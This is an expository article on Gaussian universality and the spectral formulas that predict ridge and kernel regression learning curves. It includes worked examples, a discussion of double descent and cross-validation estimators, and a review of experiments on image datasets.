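# Why Gaussian theory predicts learning curves on real data

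## The claim and the terms it needs

A learning curve gives the error of a trained model as a function of the number of examples in its training set. Statisticians and physicists have derived formulas for the entire curve for ridge regression, kernel methods and other linear models on fixed features (the numbers from which the model computes its prediction). The derivations assume Gaussian data. The formulas use only the covariance of the features and their correlation with the labels.

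Images are not Gaussian. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) plotted histograms of several image datasets along their first few directions of greatest variation. The histograms for MNIST's handwritten digits are plainly not bell curves. Those for house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) come closer, and those for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 come fairly close. Features computed from the pixels are even further from Gaussian. For example, a list that contains both a pixel value and its square cannot be jointly Gaussian, because the first number determines the second. Karkada and colleagues write that the formulas' conditions "emphatically do not apply" to any realistic case of kernel regression, but that the formulas nonetheless hold with small error, even for training sets of modest size.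 They leave as an open problem what one could prove about a dataset like CIFAR-10 that would explain this success.

### Features, errors and kernels

Suppose there are n training examples, each consisting of a vector x of p features and a label y. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 raw values, and these can serve as features directly. More often one computes the features from the pixels, for instance by running the image through a neural network and reading off its last hidden layer. A linear model then predicts w·x for some vector of weights w. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimizes

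Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + δ‖w‖².

The sum is the total squared error on the training set. The other term penalizes large weights, and the ridge δ ≥ 0 sets the strength of that penalty.

The training error is the model's average squared mistake on the n examples it was trained on. The test error is its expected squared mistake on a new example from the same source. With more features than examples and a ridge near zero, the model can usually fit every training label exactly, so the training error alone can't be used to predict the test error. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) ran such a regression on pictures of clothing, with features from a randomly initialized network. The training error stayed at zero while the test error fell as n grew.

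For features with mean zero, the covariance is the p × p matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ], whose entries are the average products of pairs of features. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, which are mutually uncorrelated directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. In images, these variances are very unequal. The effective dimension, Tr(Σ)² / Tr(Σ²), is a common measure of how evenly the variance is spread. It equals p when all directions have the same variance and drops towards 1 when a single direction dominates. Karkada and colleagues report an effective dimension of about 9 for CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10.

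Kernel methods are ridge regression on feature vectors too long to write down. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that equals the inner product ψ(x)·ψ(x′) of two such vectors. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), for example, corresponds to infinitely many features, built from products of input coordinates of every order. (Its name comes from its shape and implies nothing about the distribution of the data.) One can rewrite the ridge solution so that only kernel values appear:

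f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training examples, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each training example, and y is the vector of labels, so ψ never has to be computed.

The hidden features still have a covariance, though, and that covariance has eigenvalues and principal directions like any other. The eigenvalues are the kernel eigenvalues λᵢ. The kernel eigenfunction φᵢ(x) is the coordinate of ψ(x) along the i-th principal direction, rescaled so that its mean square is one. Equivalently, φᵢ solves

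E[K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′)] = λᵢ φᵢ(x),

where the average runs over x′ drawn from the data. The same kernel therefore has different eigenfunctions on digits and on photographs. To describe a learning task one also expands the target, the function that generates the labels, as f*(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φᵢ(x). The error formulas need the λᵢ, the vᵢ, the noise level, the ridge and n.

Most of the theorems concern the proportional regime, a limit in which n, p and the input dimension (where it differs from p) grow together at fixed ratios. In the classical limit, p stays fixed while n grows, so the sample covariance converges to the true covariance and there is little left to explain. In the proportional regime the sample covariance does not converge to the true one, but the errors still converge to values that depend on n/p, and the theory computes those values. A real dataset has one n and one p, so we need experiments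 to tell how well the limit describes it.

### The Gaussian surrogate

A Gaussian surrogate is a set of artificial feature vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance measured on the real features. If the features are pixels, the surrogate images have the same correlations between neighbouring pixels as the real images but contain no objects.

An artificial vector doesn't depict a digit, so no one can label it even or odd. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) solve this problem by assuming a second set of features, rich enough that a linear function of them reproduces every real label, and by treating both sets as jointly Gaussian. Many such sets exist, but Loureiro and colleagues prove that the choice doesn't affect the predictions, because the labels enter only through two averages over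 the real dataset, the mean of y² and the mean of y times x.

Each artificial vector g gets the label β·g plus independent Gaussian noise, where β is the best linear predictor on the full dataset and the noise variance equals the variance in the real labels that β leaves unexplained. These labels are a crude approximation of the real ones. They are continuous even if the real labels are +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones, and pure noise replaces any part of the real label that depends nonlinearly on the features.

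Gaussian universality means that an error is asymptotically the same on the real features and on their surrogate. Matching covariances do not guarantee it. *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) gives a simple counterexample. Each x has a single nonzero coordinate, in a random position, equal to √p or −√p, and the only weight vectors allowed are those whose entries are all ±1/√p. Then |w·x| is always 1, so its average is 1 for every permitted w. For Gaussian vectors with the same covariance, w·g is a standard normal variable for any fixed w, so the average of |w·g| is about 0.80, and minimizing over w can only lower it. Universality therefore requires some further property of the data, the loss or the permitted weights.

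### Four different claims

Writers on the subject use "universality" and "equivalence" for at least four claims, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

The claim about test error makes the formulas useful. Under this claim, a model fit on real features has the same test error as one fit on the surrogate at the same n. For example, Loureiro and colleagues trained ridge regression to separate even from odd MNIST digits, using features from random projections and from a fixed wavelet transform, and the theoretical curve closely followed the measured test error.

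A weaker claim is that the training error matches the Gaussian prediction. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10 images with coin flips and fitted linear classifiers to features of those images. The training losses were indistinguishable from the Gaussian prediction. For the squared loss with a vanishing ridge, that prediction is zero up to n = p and ½(1 − p/n) beyond, and does not depend even on the covariance. But with coin-flip labels, every classifier is wrong on half of all new examples, whatever the data, so the agreement carries no information about test error on a real task. Saeed and Montanari prove universality of the training error for a broad class of problems, but they need additional conditions to extend it to the test error.

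Gaussian equivalence is a claim about random nonlinear features. Take a Gaussian input x with independent coordinates, draw a random weight vector a of length one, and form the feature max(0, a·x), the output of one neuron in an untrained network. Across many such neurons, the features act in a regression as if each were

0.40 + 0.50 (a·x) + 0.30 z,

with z a standard normal variable independent of everything else. The three numbers make the mean, the correlation with a·x and the variance come out right. Nothing else about the nonlinearity matters in the proportional regime. In simulations for *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020), nonlinear features and the corresponding linear Gaussian model already gave very close results at finite size. The reason is easier to see in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural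 networks* (2020). The features themselves are not Gaussian, but a linear model works with weighted sums of them, and under suitable conditions on the weights those sums are approximately Gaussian.

However, these theorems assume inputs that are already simple. Gerace and colleagues object that earlier results of this kind covered a single Gaussian cloud observed through random features, which is very different from a real dataset with several distinct classes.

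The strongest of the four claims, the Gaussian input model, is that the raw inputs themselves can be treated as Gaussian. Karkada and colleagues make this assumption for images. They use the pixel covariance and a polynomial expansion of the target to predict the learning curves of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and reduced ImageNet, without measuring the covariance of the kernel's features. They call the assumption stronger and "more naive" than universality of the features, and so find it more surprising that it often works.

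The Gaussian input model assumes more about the data, as a toy example shows. Suppose a pixel is either black or white, coded −1 and +1 with equal probability, and one of the features is the square of its value. That square is always 1, so its variance is zero, and a surrogate built from the measured feature covariance keeps this zero. Replacing the pixel itself with a Gaussian variable of mean zero and variance one gives a square with variance 2. The measured feature covariance therefore contains information about how the inputs differ from a Gaussian, which the Gaussian input model discards. The model still needs the claim about features, because the square of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian. Karkada and colleagues therefore list Gaussian inputs and universality of the kernel's features as two separate assumptions, and their predictions need both.

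### What counts as a match

Much of learning theory aims at bounds or rates. A correct bound can still be useless. For example, Wei and colleagues found that a standard quantity in such bounds, the norm of the fitted weights divided by √n, rose with n on image data while the test error fell. A rate is better, but it doesn't determine the size of the error. Suppose the true error is 0.5 n^(−0.3) and a theory predicts n^(−0.3). The theory gets the slope on logarithmic axes exactly right, but its predicted error is twice the true error at every n, and it overstates the number of examples needed to reach a given error about tenfold.

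The Gaussian formulas face a stricter test. They have to give the value of the error at each n, constant factors included, along with any bumps in the curve, such as the peak in test error that appears near n = p when the ridge is small. They also have no parameter that one could adjust to improve the fit, since the covariance and the target's coefficients come from separate measurements, typically on a much larger sample than the training sets in question. (The measured curve is itself an average over repeated draws of the training set, because the formulas describe the typical draw.)

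A theory that predicts learning curves on real data must discard most of the data's structure, because no one can write down the distribution of natural images. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare a theory of everything about a network to a map as large as the world. Karkada and colleagues ask instead for a "reduced description", much smaller than the distribution but still sufficient for one class of learner. The covariance of 3,072 pixel values has about 4.7 million distinct entries, but for ridge regression on the pixels, the error formulas use only its 3,072 eigenvalues and 3,072 coefficients of the target. This description cannot be cut much further. When Karkada and colleagues modelled the images as a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, the predicted curves changed substantially and no longer fitted.

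The idea that large random systems behave the same regardless of their fine detail is much older than its use in machine learning. John Wishart studied the covariance matrices of Gaussian samples in 1928, Eugene Wigner modelled the spectra of heavy nuclei with random matrices in the 1950s, and in 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the limiting eigenvalue distribution of large sample covariance matrices, which is the same for Gaussian entries as for coin flips of equal variance. From the 1980s, physicists computed how many randomly labelled Gaussian patterns a linear classifier can fit, and then whole learning curves, nearly always for Gaussian inputs. Interest revived in 2018, when Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that training a sufficiently wide neural network amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. By 2020, several groups had derived essentially the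 same error equations for kernel regression. Researchers proved universality for random features with ridge regression in 2019 and with other losses soon afterwards. In 2021, Loureiro and colleagues conjectured that the Gaussian description holds for a wide class of data and feature maps, including real images. Simon and colleagues stress that the link to neural networks is limited, because a network's internal features barely change during training in the fixed-kernel regime, whereas networks in practice learn theirs.

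## How Gaussian theory computes a learning curve

The error formulas take as inputs the eigenvalues λᵢ, the target coefficients vᵢ, the noise variance σ², the ridge δ and the sample size n. For ridge regression on p features, vᵢ is √λᵢ times the i-th coordinate of the best linear predictor β in the basis of principal components. The squares vᵢ² add up to the label variance that β explains, and the remaining label variance is included in σ², as in the Gaussian surrogate.

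*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) measures the λᵢ and vᵢ on real data by diagonalizing the kernel matrix of an entire dataset. For M images, the eigenvalues of that matrix divided by M serve as the λᵢ, and each eigenvector, suitably rescaled, lists the values of one φᵢ on the M images. The coefficient vᵢ is the average of label times φᵢ over the images. With several classes, one gives each class its own 0-or-1 label, computes an error for each and adds the errors.

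### From the spectrum to the error

The calculation begins with a single unknown number κ, the effective regularization, which solves

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The left side falls steadily as κ grows, so there is only one positive solution, and a computer finds it quickly by bisection. (If the ridge is zero and there are at least as many examples as features, κ is zero.) Each direction then has a value Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), and these values give

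E₀ = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²),

test error = E₀ · ( Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ² ),

training error = δ²/(n²κ²) · test error.

The factor 1 − Lᵢ equals κ/(λᵢ + κ). Repeating the calculation for other values of n gives the whole curve. The notation follows *The Eigenlearning Framework*, by Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021). Their test error includes the noise in the test label, so it never drops below σ². Several other papers leave that noise out, so their formulas give a test error that is lower by σ².

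### What the factors mean

Each Lᵢ is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of the target's coefficient vᵢ that the fitted model recovers on average. A direction whose eigenvalue is ten times κ has Lᵢ = 0.91, and one whose eigenvalue is a tenth of κ has Lᵢ = 0.09. So κ acts as a threshold, and the model mostly learns the directions with eigenvalues above it and mostly misses the rest. As n grows, κ falls, so the model learns directions with smaller eigenvalues too.

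Without a ridge, the Lᵢ add up to n. Simon and colleagues, who call Lᵢ the learnability of a direction, prove that the learnabilities summed over all eigenfunctions equal the number of training examples exactly, for any data and any n. The total is therefore the same for every kernel, and raising one eigenvalue can only lower the learnability of the other directions. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021), an article for general readers, describes this as a zero-sum competition. The Gaussian theory also predicts that the unit of learnability added by one more example is split among the directions in proportion to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), so half-learned directions gain the most. With a positive ridge, the Lᵢ add up to n − δ/κ.

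One can rearrange the equation for κ as

κ = δ/n + (1/n) Σᵢ κλᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

If λᵢ is far below κ, its term in the sum is about λᵢ, so each direction too weak to learn effectively adds roughly its own eigenvalue to the ridge. An older approximation leaves out the sum and sets κ = δ/n. Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2019) point out in *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* that with zero ridge, this approximation would make κ zero as well, and a single example would be enough to learn any function perfectly.

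The factor E₀ comes from a feedback. The fitted coefficients vary from one training set to the next, and in the Gaussian theory the variance of the i-th one is Lᵢ²/n times the test error itself. Everything the model fails to capture, whether noise or unlearned target, disturbs the coefficients it does fit. Adding these variances to the average shortfall gives

test error = Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ² + (test error) · Σᵢ Lᵢ²/n.

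Solving for the test error produces the factor E₀, which Simon and colleagues call the overfitting coefficient. It depends on the eigenvalues, the ridge and n, and is the same for every target. If the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the test error equals E₀. More generally, a fraction 1 − 1/E₀ of the test error comes from the random choice of training set, and averaging the predictions from many training sets would remove it.

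### Two worked examples

In a simple case, there are 200 directions, all with eigenvalue 1, and n = 100 examples. The ridge is zero, the vᵢ² add up to 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The equation for κ becomes 200/(1 + κ) = 100, so κ = 1 and every Lᵢ is ½. The sum of the Lᵢ² is 50, which gives E₀ = 100/(100 − 50) = 2. The model misses half of each coefficient, so the unlearned target contributes 0.25, and the test error is 2 × (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.7. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.1. Because the eigenvalues are equal, the test error doesn't depend on how the target is spread over the 200 directions.

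Suppose the eigenvalues are unequal, with 20 strong directions of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak ones of eigenvalue 0.01, and there is no noise or ridge. It's easiest to choose κ and then work out n. For κ = 0.09, each strong direction has Lᵢ = 0.917 and each weak one has Lᵢ = 0.1. The Lᵢ sum to 18.3 + 100, so n is about 118, and E₀ is 1.29. The test error is 1.29 × (0.09/1.09)², or about 0.009, if the target lies entirely in the strong directions, and 1.29 × 0.9², or about 1.05, if it lies entirely in the weak ones.

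The second error is higher than the error of always predicting zero, which is 1. The two targets have the same size, and the model, inputs and number of examples are also the same, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from how much of each target's variance lies in the directions with large eigenvalues. Because the formula is linear in the vᵢ², a target with a share s of its variance in these strong directions has error 0.009 s + 1.05 (1 − s). Canatar and colleagues summarize a task by the fraction of the target's variance that falls in the first k directions, for every k. For a given kernel and set of inputs, and without noise, a task whose fraction is higher at every k has a lower error relative to the size of the target at every n.

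The eigenvalues of many datasets fall off roughly as a power of their rank, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α) with α > 1. With a negligible ridge, κ then falls as n^(−α), so the model has learned roughly the first n directions, up to a constant factor. If the vᵢ² fall as i^(−1−b), the total variance of the target beyond those directions falls as n^(−b), and so does the test error, provided b < 2α. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, a review by Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), derives this along with the cases in which the ridge or the noise dominates. Without a ridge, E₀ tends to α, so with noisy labels the test error tends to ασ² as n grows. A fixed ridge δ > 0 removes the excess over σ², because κ eventually follows δ/n and E₀ tends to 1. However, the noise-free part of the error then falls more slowly, as n^(−b/α).

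### The double-descent peak

In the example with 200 equal eigenvalues and no ridge, the formulas simplify to a test error of (1 − n/200) + 0.1/(1 − n/200) for n below 200, and 0.1 · n/(n − 200) for n above 200. The table gives some values, with the errors for a ridge of 20 in the last column.

| n | κ, no ridge | E₀, no ridge | Test error, no ridge | Test error, δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
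| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.05 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.37 |
| 210 | 0 | 21 | 2.10 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Between n = 150 and n = 200, more data makes the model without a ridge much worse. Statisticians call this shape double descent because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. As n approaches 200, every Lᵢ approaches 1 and the sum of the Lᵢ² approaches n, so the denominator of E₀ approaches zero and E₀ grows without bound. At that point the model has just enough freedom to fit every label exactly, including the noise, and it needs large, erratic weights to do so.

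The Lᵢ add up to n, so the sum of their squares can reach n only if n of them equal 1 and the rest equal 0. This requires a sharp drop in the eigenvalues after the n-th. Regression on p ordinary features has such a drop at n = p, because there are no further directions. A smoothly decaying kernel spectrum has no such drop, so E₀ stays moderate. A ridge also prevents the peak, because it makes the Lᵢ add up to less than n. In the table, δ = 20 is the best fixed ridge at each n, and with it the error keeps falling as n grows.

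Without noise, the peak in this example disappears. The unlearned part of the target shrinks as (1 − n/200)² while E₀ grows only as 1/(1 − n/200), so their product is the straight line 1 − n/200. But a peak can occur without label noise. In the example with 20 strong and 1,000 weak directions, when the target lies in the weak ones, the error is 1 with no data, rises to about 1.34 near n = 29, is back down to 1.05 at n = 118 and then keeps falling. At small n the model can't learn the weak directions, so a target that lies in them acts as label noise while the model fits the 20 strong ones. Atanasov and colleagues show that a spectrum with several well-separated plateaus can produce a peak at each.

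In that case the error rises from the very first example. Simon and colleagues work out when this happens, by expanding the formula around n = 0. For a noise-free target along direction i, the error initially goes up if

λᵢ < Σⱼ λⱼ² / (2(Σⱼ λⱼ + δ)).

In the example, the right side is 20.1/60, or about 0.34, so the error rises at first for targets along the weak directions and falls immediately for those along the strong directions. Unlike the peak at n = p, this initial rise does not require a sharp drop in the spectrum.

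### Where the derivations assume Gaussian features

The formulas have several independent derivations. The one by Simon and colleagues needs little beyond linear algebra, and it makes clear at which line the assumption about the data enters. They first set the ridge and the noise to zero. At the end they restore both, treating the ridge as a tiny increase in every eigenvalue and the noise as part of the target along a direction with eigenvalue zero.

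Let Φ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is φᵢ(xⱼ), the value of the i-th eigenfunction on the j-th training example, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The kernel matrix is then K = ΦᵀΛΦ, and the coefficients of the fitted function are Tv, with

T = ΛΦ(ΦᵀΛΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ.

So far everything is exact. The trace of T is n, which is the conservation law for learnability. It is also exact that

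Tᵢᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ), where 1/κᵢ = φᵢᵀ K₋ᵢ⁻¹ φᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the i-th row of Φ written as a column, and K₋ᵢ is the kernel matrix with direction i left out. This looks like the final formula, except that each κᵢ is random and differs between directions.

Simon and colleagues next replace the entries of Φ with independent standard normal variables. Flipping the sign of a row of Φ then changes nothing on average, so the off-diagonal entries of T average to zero. The vector φᵢ is independent of K₋ᵢ, and in high dimensions a sum such as φᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹φᵢ hardly varies between draws. Leaving out one of very many directions also makes little difference. All the κᵢ are therefore close to a common value κ, which the trace condition determines. Differentiating the average of T with respect to the eigenvalues gives the variances, which in turn give E₀.

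On real images the entries of Φ are uncorrelated between directions but not independent. Every entry in column j is a function of the same image xⱼ, so an unusual image can have unusual values in many directions at once. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that Φ is highly structured and justify the Gaussian replacement by how well the results fit experiments. They also say that the argument doesn't need the full Gaussian assumption, only symmetry under sign flips and random sums that concentrate around their averages.

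As far as Simon and colleagues know, Peter Sollich was the first to obtain the test-error formula, in 2001. He was studying Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian relative of kernel ridge regression in which "Gaussian" describes the prior over functions, not the distribution of the inputs. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) adapted his method in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*. They add one training example with feature values φ and follow the change in a matrix G that determines the error. The change is GφφᵀG divided by δ + φᵀGφ. The average of this fraction is hard to compute, so they average the numerator and denominator separately, treat n as a continuous variable and solve the resulting differential equation. Averaging separately is harmless if φᵀGφ is nearly the same for every example, as it is for Gaussian features spread over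 many directions, but it introduces an error if φᵀGφ is large for some images and small for others.

Bordelon and colleagues also derived the same equations with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data, and Canatar and colleagues used it to include label noise. Simon and colleagues say both papers implicitly assume Gaussian features. In *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that the observations can be treated as Gaussian when computing the mean and variance of the fitted function. Under this assumption, they prove bounds on the formulas' error at finite n. The bounds are small only if the ridge δ is much larger than √n times the sum of the eigenvalues. In the first worked example, that product is 2,000 and the best ridge is only 20, so the formulas are far more accurate in practice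 than the bounds guarantee.

Statisticians reached the same result by studying linear regression. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, by Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), mainly studies features of the form x = Σ^(1/2) z, where the entries of z are independent and identically distributed. It proves its results without requiring those entries to be Gaussian. But its model includes the independence that Simon and colleagues assume as an approximation, and for real images there may be no linear transformation that makes the features independent. Later proofs do not require independence.

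The review by Atanasov and colleagues probably gives the shortest derivation. For Gaussian data, the sample covariance equals Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the true covariance and W is the sample covariance of n vectors of independent standard normal variables. W therefore acts as multiplicative noise on Σ. The S-transform, a tool from random matrix theory, shows that on average the sample covariance can be replaced by Σ if the ridge δ/n is also multiplied by a factor S, and the product is κ. To extend this from linear regression to kernels, Atanasov and colleagues have to assume that the kernel's features can be replaced by Gaussian ones. They mention cases in which this is proved, such as inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, but warn that in general it isn't obvious when the assumption holds. It fails in some low-dimensional problems.

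Cohen and colleagues show in another way what the Gaussian step leaves out. They expand the average prediction for large n at a fixed positive ridge, without assuming anything about the distribution of the inputs. The leading term contains only the eigenvalues and the target coefficients. The first correction contains fourth moments of the eigenfunctions, of the form E[φᵢφⱼφₖ²]. For independent Gaussian features, these vanish unless i = j. For real data, they can be nonzero when i ≠ j, and then the target's component along direction i contributes to the prediction along direction j. The covariance doesn't determine these moments, so the Gaussian formulas can only be accurate if the total effect of these terms is small.

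### Estimating the test error from the training set

Statisticians call the error formula an omniscient risk estimate because it uses the eigenvalues and target coefficients of the whole population. The relation between training and test error gives a way to estimate test error from the training set alone.

The ratio of the two errors, δ²/(n²κ²), doesn't involve the target or the noise. If one knows κ, one can therefore measure the training error and divide. By the equation for κ, δ/(nκ) = 1 − Σᵢ Lᵢ/n, and so

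test error = training error / (1 − Σᵢ Lᵢ/n)².

The sum of the Lᵢ still depends on the population eigenvalues. For large n, however, it is close to the trace of the matrix H = K(K + δI)⁻¹, which turns the training labels into the model's predictions on the training set. Putting Tr(H) in its place gives

test error ≈ training error / (1 − Tr(H)/n)².

This is generalized cross-validation, which statisticians introduced in the late 1970s, long before the Gaussian theory of kernel regression.

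The same substitution gives κ ≈ 1/Tr[(K + δI)⁻¹]. Since the model's errors on the training set are the entries of δ(K + δI)⁻¹y, the training error equals (δ²/n) yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y. Multiplying this by n²κ²/δ² makes the δ² cancel and leaves

test error ≈ n · yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (Tr[(K + δI)⁻¹])².

Jacot and colleagues named this expression the kernel alignment risk estimator. For any positive ridge, it is algebraically the same as generalized cross-validation. If K is invertible, the estimator is also defined at δ = 0, where the training error is zero and generalized cross-validation would divide zero by zero.

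In the first worked example with a ridge of 20, κ is 1.35 and the ratio δ/(nκ) is 0.148. The theory gives a training error of about 0.015 and a test error of 0.67, about 45 times as large. The model would look nearly perfect from its training error alone, but the estimator recovers the test error from the same 100 examples. Jacot and colleagues propose using the estimator to choose the kernel and the ridge without setting any data aside.

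An older argument for the same estimator does not use the population eigenvalues. If we leave out example i, refit the ridge regression and predict yᵢ, the error is exactly the original training error on that example divided by 1 − Hᵢᵢ. This identity holds for any data. Replacing each Hᵢᵢ with their average, Tr(H)/n, gives generalized cross-validation, so the estimator can work whenever the Hᵢᵢ are nearly equal. An accurate estimate on real images is therefore weaker evidence for the Gaussian theory than an accurate learning curve. The estimator also applies only to the training set at hand, whereas the omniscient formula predicts the error at values of n for which nobody has trained a model.

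## How well the predictions match real datasets

In most tests of the error formulas, researchers compute the eigenvalues λᵢ and target coefficients vᵢ from a whole pool of labelled examples, usually thousands of images. They then compare the predicted curve with the average error over many random training sets of each size.

### Kernels on digits and small photographs

Bordelon and colleagues tested the predictions on a pool of 8,000 MNIST digits, using the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network. This fixed kernel describes how such a network trains when its layers are infinitely wide. The predicted curve agreed with the measured errors of both kernel regression and an actual network trained on the same digits. When they split the error into contributions from groups of eigenfunctions, those from groups with larger eigenvalues fell faster as n grew, as the formulas predict.

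Canatar and colleagues used the kernel of a two-layer network on two tasks, telling zeros from ones and telling eights from nines, and the formulas reproduced the learning curves for both. The error falls faster on zeros and ones. The eigenvalues can't explain this difference because they are nearly the same for both pairs of digits, but the target coefficients can. For zeros and ones, more of the label variance lies in the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

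With a Gaussian kernel and a small ridge, the formulas also matched the curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Canatar and colleagues then added noise of variance 0.5 to the labels, and on both datasets the error rose to a double-descent peak before it fell. They fitted the model to 150 random training sets to separate the error caused by the choice of training set from the error that would remain if the predictions were averaged over training sets. The formulas matched both parts, and only the first had a peak. The derivation assumes large n, but the formulas matched the average curves even for a handful of examples, although at that size the error varied a lot between training sets.

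In these experiments the evaluation images came from the pool, whereas Simon and colleagues used a separate test set. For two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they computed the theory's inputs from about 10,000 training images and measured errors on about 1,000 test images. The predictions agreed well with the results from kernel regression and from trained networks of 500 neurons per layer. Simon and colleagues also measured the learnability of the labels directly, as the overlap between the fitted function and the true labels, and it also followed the prediction.

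The same group varied the ridge on a two-class version of MNIST. The theory predicts two regimes. When δ/n is well above the value κ would have without a ridge, κ is close to δ/n, the training error is close to the test error, and more examples don't help unless δ/n also shrinks. When δ/n is well below that value, reducing the ridge further hardly changes the test error, and only more data will lower it. The measured training and test errors followed the predicted curves through both regimes, and the switch between them happened at the predicted ridge for each n.

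The evidence so far is mostly plots in which the measured points lie on or near the predicted curves, and papers describe the agreement with words such as "perfect" and "remarkable". A gap of ten per cent is barely visible on a plot that spans several powers of ten.

### Fixed features and trained features

The pool of images can be larger when the features can be written down explicitly, because we then diagonalize their p × p covariance instead of a kernel matrix with a row for every image. Loureiro and colleagues used all 70,000 MNIST images in a task that separated even from odd digits. The wavelet transform and the random projections each gave 1,953 features. With a small ridge, the measured test error had a double-descent peak, which the theory predicted accurately.

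Features learned by a network are a harder case, because training adapts them to the labels. Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network on all of Fashion-MNIST to tell clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it. They took snapshots of the network at several stages of training, removed the last layer from each, and ran ridge regression on the remaining 2,352 outputs. The predicted training and test errors agreed closely with the measured ones at every stage, although the covariance changed greatly. After 200 passes through the data, only 380 of the covariance's eigenvalues were nonzero. With almost no ridge, test error peaks where n equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so training moves the peak to a much smaller n.

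The network's training set included every picture in the pool, so the low test errors don't show how well features learned this way work on new pictures. The comparison with theory is still fair, because the trained network's features are a fixed function of the image, and the formulas are only meant to predict the test error of a linear model fitted to n examples from the pool.

On these same features, Loureiro and colleagues also used the sign of the model's output to classify examples, and the share of mistakes predicted by the Gaussian theory clearly disagreed with the measured share. The squared error of a given linear model depends only on averages of products of pairs of features and labels, but the share of mistakes depends on the whole distribution of the output. For example, a model that outputs 0.5 for every example with the label +1 has a squared error of 0.25 on those examples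 and makes no mistakes. A model that outputs −1 for one in sixteen of them and +1 for the rest has the same squared error but misclassifies 6% of them.

The theory also failed for logistic regression, which replaces the squared error with the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The task was to separate animals from other objects in grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. At n = 2,048, twice the number of features, a histogram of w·x differed from the predicted bell curve, particularly in the tails. The prediction held when Loureiro and colleagues repeated the experiment on images from a generative adversarial network, a network trained to turn random numbers into realistic pictures.

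We can't tell from this experiment whether the real images or their labels cause the failure, because both changed at once. The artificial images had labels from another trained network, while the real images kept their human labels. Loureiro and colleagues ask whether some other model of the labels would reproduce the real curves.

In a more elaborate experiment with colour images, a generator turned 100 independent Gaussian numbers into a picture. A four-layer network, trained on real CIFAR-10 to about 75% accuracy, labelled the pictures. Loureiro and colleagues then fitted logistic regression to features from a different network, taken before training and after 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data. The theory predicted the error rate well for all four sets of features, including the odd result that the untrained network's features gave fewer errors than those from early in training. So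 a Gaussian theory can predict classification errors on features not designed to be Gaussian, at least when the labelling rule is known.

### Estimates from the training set alone

Generalized cross-validation and its equivalent, the kernel alignment risk estimator, need no pool. Jacot and colleagues tested the estimator on MNIST sevens and nines, with n between 100 and 2,000, and on the particle-physics dataset Higgs, with n = 1,000. Each Higgs example is a list of 31 numbers, and the task is to tell signal events from background. The researchers compared each estimate with the error on 1,000 further examples, using three kernels and a wide range of ridges and kernel widths. The estimates followed the test error closely. At n = 100 they scattered from one training set to the next, but their average was still close to the test error.

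With 200 digits, the estimator also identified the kernel width and ridge with the lowest test error. Four-fold cross-validation found them too, but it has to refit the model for each fold. The likelihood, a common criterion for choosing kernels in Gaussian process regression, favoured ridges that were too large.

Wei and colleagues ran a much larger test on residual networks of 18 to 101 layers, a standard design for image recognition. The features are the derivatives of a network's output with respect to each of its parameters, so each image has millions of features. Most of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kernel regression, here a linear model on these features, comes close to the accuracy achieved in practice. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified 6.7% of test images, compared with 4.3% after retraining the whole network and 14.0% for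 a linear model on the network's last layer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 19.0%, 15.9% and 33.9%.

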